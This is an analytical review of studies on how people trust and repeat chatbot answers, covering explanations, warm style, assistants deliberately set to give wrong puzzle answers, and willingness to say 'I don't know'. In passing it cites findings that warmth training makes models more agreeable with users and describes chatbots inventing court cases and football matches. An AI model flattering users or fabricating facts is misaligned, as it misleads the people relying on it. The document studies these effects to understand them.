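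A chatbot's answers all appear in the same clean type, so legibility can hardly explain why people believe one and doubt another. Good grammar and orderly structure might make people more likely to believe chatbots in general. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies this idea to AI text and reports that 81 people, given no other signals, failed to distinguish fluent hallucinations from true text. The hallucinations got an average rating of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. This shows that well-written falsehoods can pass for truth, but it doesn't by itself show that the good writing is responsible. A direct test would compare how readily people believe the same falsehood in smooth and clumsy prose.

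### Explanations and false trust

When a chatbot explains its answer, people get more text and more reasons at once. In an experiment with entrance-exam problems, Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation and paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some participants saw only the answer, and others saw arguments for and against it. Three more groups saw one-sided material. The first read an explanation that another model had written afterwards to defend the answer. The second read the full *reasoning trace*, the working text that the model DeepSeek R1 produced before answering. The third read a summary of that trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots display.

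The d′ values in the table follow from the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust (share of accepted answers that were wrong) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
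| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The full trace led them to accept many more right answers and nearly the same share of wrong ones, and it gave the highest d′ in the table, a measure of how well people told the two apart. The explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points, compared with almost 14 for right answers.

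None of these differences is firmly established. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to seven answers. The problems that participants said they couldn't solve most resemble the questions people bring to a chatbot. On those, false trust was 54.3% with no explanation, 53.6% with a defence of the answer, 45.9% with arguments on both sides and 43.9% with the full trace. The safest reading is that explanations make people accept more answers. Palod and colleagues report that an earlier study by Kim and colleagues also found this, for both right and wrong answers. It is uncertain whether explanations also help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

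Feeling that an explanation helped was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the explanations written afterwards by another model, which had no part in producing the answer, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. Finding a trace unhelpful was a more useful warning, because most of the answers in that group were wrong. People accepted 35.6% of them, and their judgments were more often correct than when they found the trace helpful (66.7% against 55.8%).

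### Warm chatbots and the decision to check

Yazan and colleagues also used their experiment with six factual questions to test whether a friendly chatbot makes people check answers less. Some participants saw plain answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Participants noticed the difference in style, rating the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

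Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people visited ordinary websites, consulted other AI tools or asked the chatbot a follow-up question. Their choice depended much more on how much they trusted chatbots in general. People with high trust were less likely to look at outside sources and more likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Steven Schwartz similarly asked ChatGPT whether the case it had invented was real.

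When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people would give its answer as their own were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral version would have about a two-in-three chance of agreeing with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8% higher odds to almost four times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when conflicting sources leave them unsure, which would make it especially harmful when the chatbot is wrong. Their results don't clearly show that warmth matters more for wrong answers. The coefficient was 0.72 for wrong answers (p = .030) and 0.66 for right ones (p = .057), so the effects are nearly the same size, although only the first is significant at the usual threshold. A simpler interpretation is that warmth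 made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With four options, people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one.

The number of ordinary websites people checked didn't predict their accuracy, perhaps because a quick search could easily turn up a page with the same misleading answer as the chatbot's. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual, so the kind of person who uses several tools may already be more accurate.

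The sample was unusual in two ways. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That is a sensible way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it could also remove some who believed the chatbot. The experiment may therefore understate how readily people accept its answers.

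The same researchers then found that warmth could make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended to cover its risks. They then talked to an assistant that gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. It was based on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than those in the experiments on wording and length. Some people got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, some got explanations tailored to their job or hobbies, some got both, and some got neither.

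The plain version, with neither warmth nor tailoring, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either feature made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither feature had a detectable effect on people's final decisions. The experiment had no right or wrong answer, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about agreement with wrong answers, but it casts doubt on the idea that warmth generally makes people more likely to accept what a chatbot says.

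Warmth could still spread falsehoods in another way. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with the user. In the flood-barrier experiment, though, people sided with the assistant even when it wasn't warm. In every group, including the one with the plain assistant, most of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

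## Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

Most of the experiments on wording showed participants an AI answer whether or not they wanted one, but outside the laboratory people usually choose whether to ask a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants that choice by putting an optional assistant beside seven reasoning puzzles. They secretly varied whether its answers were right. People who consulted it usually followed its wrong answers, but this lowered their accuracy much less than one might expect, because many would have made the same mistakes alone.

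### A tempting wrong answer

The best-known puzzle of this kind asks for the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat, when the pair sells for $1.10. Most people first think of 10 cents. drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who attribute this to how naturally $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

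The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question a tempting first answer. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles, each with one tempting wrong answer. The assistant was ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and participants could ask it about anything. If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants then typed whatever answer they chose.

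Study 1 had 359 participants, who did the puzzles in a university laboratory. The assistant was available to 238 of them, and the other 121 worked alone.

| | No assistant | Right advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

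People were somewhat better than chance at telling right advice from wrong, with a d′ of about 0.6. They were also very willing to take the assistant's advice, rejecting only one wrong answer in five.

### How much the wrong advice cost

The 79.8% follow rate covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant. People consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Even that figure overstates the harm, because people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, often with the same tempting answer. The fairest measure is the drop in accuracy from 45.8% with no assistant to 31.5% when wrong advice was available, a loss of about 14 percentage points.

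If an unopened chat window makes no difference, the whole loss came from the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, and their accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points. The drop was similar in Study 2, which had no time limit. Participants who used the assistant at least twice solved 20.4% of the puzzles on which its advice was wrong, compared with 46.9% for puzzles done without the assistant.

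People consulted the assistant on about 53 of every 100 puzzles with wrong advice. If they would have done as well alone as the average participant, they would have got 24 of those 53 right. By this rough estimate, the wrong advice displaced about 14 of the 24 right answers, or six in ten. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people gave up a right answer in only 20% of cases when an AI system contradicted it. The tasks were different, but most of those people had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask before working anything out. This fits the idea that people resist advice less when they have no answer of their own to defend.

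Participants chose whether to consult the assistant, and those who did differed from those who didn't. In Study 2, frequent users scored about a point higher on a scale of trust in AI than people who used the assistant once or never, and said they enjoyed effortful thought slightly less. The two groups did equally well on a short reasoning test. The comparison between right and wrong advice is still fair, because participants decided to ask before they knew what the assistant would say. But the 79.8% may not apply to people who would never have asked, such as someone who comes across an AI summary above their search results.

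Consulting the assistant wasn't foolish, even though it was wrong about half the time. Averaging over right and wrong advice, people with access got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% without it. Right advice added 25.2 points and wrong advice took away 14.3. If e is the assistant's error rate and people's behaviour stays the same, access stops helping when

$$25.2\,(1-e) = 14.3\,e$$

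which gives an e of about 0.64. The assistant would have to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles before people were better off without it.

Access also raised people's overall confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. Their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, so part of the extra confidence was unwarranted. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, which measured confidence after each answer, people were no less confident when the advice was wrong than when it was right. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that, in separate research, people who used ChatGPT for logical reasoning overestimated how well they had done. People presumably hesitate less to repeat an answer they feel sure of, but Shaw and Nave didn't ask anyone to pass an answer on.

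### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected a time limit to make people rely more on the assistant. In Study 2, they gave 228 of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the assistant on all but one puzzle, which served as a baseline. The limit made people less accurate. On the baseline puzzle, 32.6% of people with the limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of those without it. Earlier research on these puzzles without AI, including Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin's *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* (2024), suggests the same effect.

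But the time limit did not make people rely more on the assistant. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without a limit, and followed its wrong advice about equally often (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). They followed its right advice less often (67.4%, compared with 80.3%), though chance could explain why the limit affected right advice more than wrong advice. Consulting the assistant takes time, and Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some people may have meant to follow right advice but not finished. Right advice still helped people who used the assistant often. Under the time limit, they got 71.3% of puzzles right when right advice was available, but only 12.1% when the advice was wrong.

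In Study 3, 238 of 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
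| Correct with no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with right advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice slightly more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, improved greatly, from about 0.3 to 1.2. A general loss of trust can't explain this, because it would have made people reject more right advice too. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, who had to accept or reject all of a model's forecasts together, these people could judge each answer separately, and they used the feedback to become more selective.

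Feedback doesn't always have this effect. Zhang's students got it after every question and still kept misjudging the chatbot. Feedback may have worked with the puzzles because their answers are easy to verify, as Shaw points out in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), while factual claims often aren't. If so, feedback would probably do less to protect someone from an invented court case, unless it also prompted them to check a legal database.

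The bonus and feedback also failed to reduce the harm from wrong advice. Nave says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". In the group without a bonus or feedback, people scored 11.7 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with no assistant. In the group with both, they scored 18.7 points lower. People in the second group tried harder and solved more puzzles alone, so there were more puzzles that wrong advice could make them miss. The scores without the assistant are based on one puzzle per person, and the increase from 11.7 to 18.7 could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a decrease. On average, an assistant that was wrong half the time no longer helped this group, who got 63.3% of the puzzles right with it and 64.2% without it.

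Study 3 combined the bonus with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Payment may have had some effect by itself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people consulted AI less when they were paid for accuracy, though they could also decline to answer. Immediate feedback is rare in ordinary chatbot use. Steven Schwartz got feedback only after he had filed the invented cases.

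### Trust in AI and enjoyment of thinking

Shaw and Nave measured three traits in all their studies: trust in AI, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and *need for cognition* (how much someone enjoys effortful thought). Trust was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, a participant one standard deviation more trusting than average had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice after consulting the assistant, which would raise a 50% chance of following it to about 78%. More trusting people also consulted the assistant more often.

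A participant one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had 77% lower odds of following wrong advice in Study 1, but fluid intelligence did not predict this in Study 2. People who enjoyed effortful thought consulted the assistant less in Study 1 and did better on puzzles with wrong advice. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it in either study. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three studies, all three traits predicted whether people followed wrong advice.

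The effect of fluid intelligence is unsurprising, because someone who can solve the puzzle will notice that the advice is wrong. It is much less certain whether fluid intelligence would protect anyone from a false date or citation. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so people who had just relied on the assistant and believed it had helped them may have reported more trust for that reason. But Yazan and colleagues also found that people with more trust in chatbots were less likely to look at outside sources, so the timing probably doesn't fully explain the trust result.

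In the pooled data, the accuracy of people who trusted AI more depended more on whether its advice was right, so they should gain more from a good assistant as well as lose more to a bad one. Asking people to think harder, instead of trying to change how much they trust AI, may mainly help people who already think hard. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Harvard research on interface features that force users to think before accepting AI advice. The features most helped people with a greater need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

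### Does following wrong advice amount to surrender?

Shaw and Nave call their finding *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI answer with minimal scrutiny and let it replace their own judgment. The idea builds on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), to which Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They contrast surrender with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator.

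To measure surrender, Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant and got wrong advice. They counted following the advice as surrender (73.2% of cases), and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but gave another wrong answer. This classification relies on the outcome, although surrender is defined by how people think. It therefore counts someone as having surrendered if they work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, get 10 cents, and see the assistant give the same answer, even though they did some thinking of their own. It also leaves out people who copy a right answer without reading the explanation, who fit the definition exactly.

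The puzzles make this problem worse because Shaw and Nave define surrender as overriding intuition, but the wrong advice was the answer that intuition already suggests. An assistant that says "10 cents" may be confirming a person's first thought instead of replacing it. The experiments would separate these possibilities better if the assistant gave a wrong answer that hardly anyone reaches alone, such as 20 cents. Such an answer would also be more like most fabrications, including the match Copilot invented between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv, which no one had already suspected.

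Study 3 partially tested this idea. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people follow the assistant mainly because they think it is accurate, showing them its errors should make them follow it less. If they have stopped thinking for themselves, the feedback should have less effect. The rate at which people followed wrong advice fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, which suggests that much of the earlier reliance was ordinary trust in a source that seemed reliable. Shaw and Nave emphasise the majority who still followed the wrong advice. Those people may have stopped thinking for themselves, or they may have found the puzzles too hard to solve on their own.

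Shimabukuro (2026), in a critique written with help from the chatbot Claude, objects that Shaw and Nave never show how surrender differs in practice from *automation bias*, an older term for the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But they don't identify a result that one idea predicts and the other rules out, so the objection seems right. Shimabukuro also argues that the puzzles are unlike most of what people ask AI. Shaw had largely conceded this in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), where he called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

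Marcoccia and colleagues object that following AI advice is usually rational, so a drop in independent judgment may be a sensible division of labour instead of a failure. Shaw and Nave agree that surrendering judgment to an AI isn't always irrational, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense when the AI is right. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that Shaw and Nave recorded whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would rather have said "I don't know".

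Other researchers have quickly taken up the term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats surrender as an especially serious form of misplaced reliance, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why students who relied on generative AI for mathematics retained less. Like the puzzle experiments, the second paper infers how people were thinking from their performance. "Surrender" is a vivid name for accepting advice uncritically, but the evidence for what people did with the advice is much stronger than the evidence that they had stopped thinking.

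### When errors are rarer

Few people would keep using a chatbot that got half of its simple arithmetic wrong. The error rate in these experiments gives researchers many wrong answers to study, but the experiments don't show what happens when an assistant is nearly always right. People might check less and miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

Research on automation gives some reasons to expect this. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe people favouring a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In their 1990s work on automated decision aids, Mosier and Skitka distinguished errors of commission, such as acting on a false alert, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because no alert appeared. Repeating a fabrication is an error of commission. In their 2010 review of automation bias and complacency, Parasuraman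 and Manzey concluded that *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that experts are prone to it too. Shaw and Nave's participants had only the puzzle to attend to, so a busy police officer or lawyer might check even less.

People also have reason to check less when errors are rare, because each error takes longer to find. If checking an answer takes two minutes and half the answers are wrong, a person finds an error every four minutes on average. At an error rate of 5%, finding one takes 40 minutes, and at 1% it takes more than three hours. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found no errors may reasonably stop checking, and then has no protection if the 51st is false.

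In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe a related finding, the "lumberjack effect": the more of a task a system takes over, the more it helps while it works and the more performance suffers when it fails. They were replying to critics who doubted that this holds in complex real settings. The effect is only indirect evidence about vigilance because it concerns how much of the work people hand over, not how rare the errors are. But a chatbot that supplies a finished answer does take over most of the work.

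Shaw and Nave kept the error rate at about half throughout, so they didn't test whether people check less when errors are rarer. Their results may still be relevant to that question, because they didn't tell participants how often the assistant would be wrong. Many participants had probably used chatbots that made far fewer mistakes, and may have expected the same here. If so, the 80% who followed wrong advice were acting as people do when they believe an assistant is reliable, and the feedback in Study 3 showed participants that this one wasn't.

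A much more accurate assistant would lead people to adopt fewer wrong answers per puzzle, even if they stopped questioning it entirely. When the assistant was wrong on half the puzzles, people adopted a wrong answer from it on about 21 of every 100. If it were wrong on 5%, people who asked about every puzzle and believed every answer would adopt only 5 wrong answers per 100. But people also ask a reliable assistant more questions. Someone who asked five times as many and believed every answer would adopt about 25 wrong ones, and would have less reason to suspect any of them.

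## Film questions and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six difficult questions about films and let them skip any question. People hardly ever skipped one when an AI answer was available, although the AI was nearly always wrong.

### Questions chosen to defeat the AI

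The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Language models learn mostly from text, and few people write such details down, so a model often has to guess. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that was easy to build into a survey. When it was asked which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, its answers varied between a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

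Repeating a chatbot's answers can be sensible when it is usually right. In this study the advice was almost always wrong, so following it couldn't be a good strategy, and the researchers could measure the harm when people said "I don't know" less often.

Participants typed their answers freely, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand. They counted blank responses, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspending judgment, and a tentative guess, such as "green?", as an answer.

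In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and some of them could ask the model about each one. People without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with it. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b used recorded replies. It had 310 participants, and those who asked for advice saw one of three replies that the model had given in Study 1a. The rates of suspended judgment in Study 1b were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

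How often people suspended judgment varied much more without AI than with it. Across the five experiments, excluding the groups that played for money, people suspended judgment on 17% to 44% of the questions without AI and on 1% to 6% with it. The size of the drop therefore depends mostly on how willing people were to admit ignorance without AI. The 17% comes from Study 2, where people rated their confidence after every question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that this encouraged guessing.

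### False answers per 100 questions

Study 2 had 812 participants and also measured confidence and correctness. Among those with no money at stake, AI access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. People without AI were quite well calibrated.

How we calculate the number of false answers depends on whether "correctness" is a share of all six questions or only of those people answered. The paper doesn't specify which, but the sample sizes settle it. If correctness were a share of answered questions, anyone who declined all six would have no score and would drop out of the analysis. Some people almost certainly did decline all six, yet the correctness analyses include everyone in Studies 2 and 4 and leave out one person in Study 3. Correctness must therefore be a share of all six questions, and every response that was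 neither correct nor a suspension was false. For the groups without money at stake, this gives the following numbers per 100 questions.

| | Judgment suspended | Right answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17.3 | 27.6 | 55.1 |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1.4 | 10.0 | 88.6 |
| Study 3, no AI | 31.7 | 27.8 | 40.5 |
| Study 3, AI on request | 1.7 | 10.5 | 87.8 |
| Study 4, no AI | 34.5 | 27.1 | 38.4 |
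| Study 4, AI shown to everyone | 1.2 | 7.2 | 91.6 |

In Studies 3 and 4, AI access more than doubled the number of false answers. A little over 60% of the increase corresponds to the fall in suspended judgment, and the rest to the fall in right answers. In Study 2, where people without AI already guessed often, the split was about even.

The fall in right answers probably overstates how much knowledge people gave up, because the answer key was lenient. It accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and "a car" for Monica's 2008 blue Toyota Aygo, so some of the right answers without AI must have been lucky guesses. Two of the AI's 18 recorded replies also gave answers the key accepted, green for the turtle and white for the *Beckham* uniform (though it described white shirts with blue details). If the coders marked both as right, someone who copied every reply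 would have scored 11% on average. The people with AI got 7 to 11% right, so they may have contributed almost nothing of their own.

Press reports make the results look tidier than they are by combining figures from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that AI access cut willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%, cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The first pair of figures comes from Study 1b, the second from Studies 2 to 4 combined, and the third from Study 2 alone. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) combines the same results. In the experiments, false answers increased between 1.6-fold and 2.4-fold, because people without AI also gave many false answers. Subtracting the reported "I don't know"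 and accuracy rates from 100 would wrongly suggest that false answers tripled, from 29 to 88 per 100 questions.

### Ten cents a question

In Studies 2 to 4, about half the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by suspending judgment. Study 2 stated these rules once, at the start. Study 3, with 843 participants, repeated them at every question and dropped the confidence ratings. The table below shows how the payments changed the behaviour of people with AI, again per 100 questions except in the first row.

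| People with AI, without money → with money | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they asked the AI (of 6) | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | shown to everyone |
| Judgment suspended | 1.4 → 1.8 | 1.7 → 7.8 | 1.2 → 7.1 |
| Right answers | 10.0 → 17.3 | 10.5 → 16.0 | 7.2 → 14.3 |
| False answers | 88.6 → 80.9 | 87.8 → 76.2 | 91.6 → 78.6 |

Putting money at stake prevented roughly 8 to 13 false answers per 100 questions, a useful reduction for such small sums. But people with AI still said "I don't know" to at most 8% of questions, while those without AI did so for 21 to 41%.

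Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people suspend judgment more often, but that this effect would be smaller when AI was available. The predicted negative interaction was not significant in any of the three studies (p = .312, .506 and .784). In Study 3, for example, money raised suspension by 8.9 percentage points without AI and 6.2 points with it. The margin of error on the difference between those increases is about 8 points either way, so AI could still moderately weaken the effect of money. An exploratory analysis did find an interaction for correctness in Studies 3 and 4, where money produced more right answers only among people with AI.

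A model from memory research helps to explain why ten cents did so little. According to Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, people estimate the probability that their best answer is right and give it only if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which depends on what they stand to gain or lose. If a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l, and silence costs nothing, then answering pays on average when

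$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% confident. People in Study 2 who had AI and stood to win or lose money were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate answering was a good bet. At that level of confidence, a wrong answer would have to cost almost 2.8 times what a right one earned before not answering became the better choice.

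This also suggests that people may answer more often simply because AI makes them more confident, without any change in how confident they need to be before answering. That explanation is simpler than the one Marcoccia and colleagues favour. They propose that people lower this threshold when a fluent answer is available. The rise in confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 fits the simpler explanation well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether people with AI answer more often than equally confident people without it. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

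The ten-cent stake was less trivial than it sounds, since the base payment was only £0.30 and six right answers would have earned $0.60. By the payment rule, the average person with AI lost between 36 and 39 cents, when typing "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing. Still, larger penalties might well have a stronger effect. Koriat and Goldsmith describe memory tests in which some participants faced equal gains and losses, while others lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. The second group's answers were 15 percentage points more accurate, and a quarter of the group made no errors. But they also held back right answers, so the share of all tested items they got right was 13 points lower.

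Harsher penalties work only if people can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In a simulation by Koriat and Goldsmith, when confidence was unrelated to accuracy, withholding answers reduced the number of correct ones without making the rest more reliable. Someone who feels as sure of an AI system's false answers as of its true ones is in much the same position.

### Answers nobody asked for

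In Studies 1 to 3 people chose whether to ask, so we don't know how those who didn't ask would have behaved if they had. Study 4, with 853 participants, removed that choice by showing one of the recorded replies beside every question, much as a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. Without money at stake, suspended judgment fell from 35% to 1%, about the same as when people had to ask.

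People in Study 3 had already asked the AI on 88% of the questions, so displaying the answer to everyone in Study 4 reached relatively few new readers, which makes the similarity less surprising. Those new readers apparently behaved like the rest. If they had ignored the displayed answers, suspension in Study 4 should have stayed well above 1%.

Study 4 also helps to explain why people gave more right answers when money was at stake. In Studies 2 and 3, those people asked the AI less often, which could by itself account for the improvement. In Study 4, participants couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, yet money raised their share of right answers by just as much, from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected some of the advice after seeing it. It is less certain where their right answers came from, because the researchers did not record whether anyone consulted other sources.

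### From silence to a false statement

When an experiment requires an answer, people who reject the advice still have to give one, and it may be just as false. In the film experiments, people could decline to answer, and without AI they often did. In Study 3, people without AI left about 32 of every 100 questions unanswered, while people with AI left fewer than 2. So people with AI answered roughly 30 questions in every 100 that they would otherwise have left unanswered, and about nine in ten of all the answers they gave were false. This drop in unanswered questions is closer to a measure of passing on fabrications than a follow rate is, because a false answer reaches other people only if someone decides to give it.

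Other research suggests that confidence strongly influences this decision when there is an audience. Martín-Luengo, Luna and Shtyrov (2023), in *Conversational pragmatics*, had 25 people in Russia answer 400 general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence. After each answer, participants imagined a setting and chose whether to report the answer there or withhold it. On difficult questions they reported 63% of their answers to friends, 59% in court, 58% on a date and 55% in a job interview. Those answers were right only about a quarter of the time, no better than picking one of the four options at random. Confidence mattered more than the setting, with correlations between confidence and reporting of 0.80 to 0.82. If an AI answer raises confidence as much as it did in Study 2, people will probably repeat it in most company. (The audience was imaginary, and 25 people is a small sample.)

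Participants in the film experiments had no audience and typed their answers into a survey for researchers they would never meet. Quizzes also tend to encourage people to answer. The coders scored a tentative answer like "green?" the same as a flat statement, although a listener would know that the speaker was guessing. People without AI, who were only about 30% confident, presumably gave more of these tentative answers, so the AI may have increased the number of certain-sounding false statements by more than the table shows.

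The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* reports an older study in which about 100 people answered general-knowledge questions with and without web access. They were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know when they had it. The apparent conflict with the film results comes from the order of events. According to Risko, in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, participants first said whether they knew the answer, and those with web access then had to look up whatever they didn't know, so saying "I don't know" was a step towards finding out. In the film experiments, people responded after they had seen the AI's answer, or at least had the chance to. Both results could easily be true of the same person, who readily admits ignorance before a web search but is much less willing to admit it to other people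 once an answer is on the screen.

### What participants could have known

Participants couldn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. Someone whose usual chatbot gets most facts right has good reason to believe its answer about a turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation as an explanation, but it guarantees only that following the advice turned out badly, not that doing so was unreasonable at the time. The published procedure mentions no feedback, so participants couldn't learn from the AI's mistakes as those in Shaw and Nave's third study did.

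People who knew the films could have noticed a few warning signs. One recorded reply said that Monica Bellucci played Monica, when the actress was Paola Cortellesi, and another called the *Beckham* team the Hustlers instead of the Hounslow Harriers. Participants couldn't see the clearest sign, that the model had put three different animals on the same ship, because each of them saw only one of the three replies to a question. Money led people to reject more of the advice, which suggests that some of them had doubts they would otherwise have ignored.

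A different model would have changed the results considerably. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatGPT and Gemini got everything right by the study's answer key except Monica's vehicle. ChatGPT's answer was a scooter, and Gemini's was that she had no car and took the bus. Claude got the hairstyle, the uniform and the pet right but described the turtle as purple and named the wrong model of Toyota for Monica. Its answer about the ship was that the figurehead changes from one album to the next.

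Someone who copied every answer from ChatGPT-5.5 or Gemini would have given about 83 right answers and 17 false ones per 100 questions. People without AI in Study 3 gave 28 right and 41 false. Access to either model would therefore have more than halved the false answers. The figures of 88 and 92 apply to these questions with this particular model, and are little evidence about chatbots in general.

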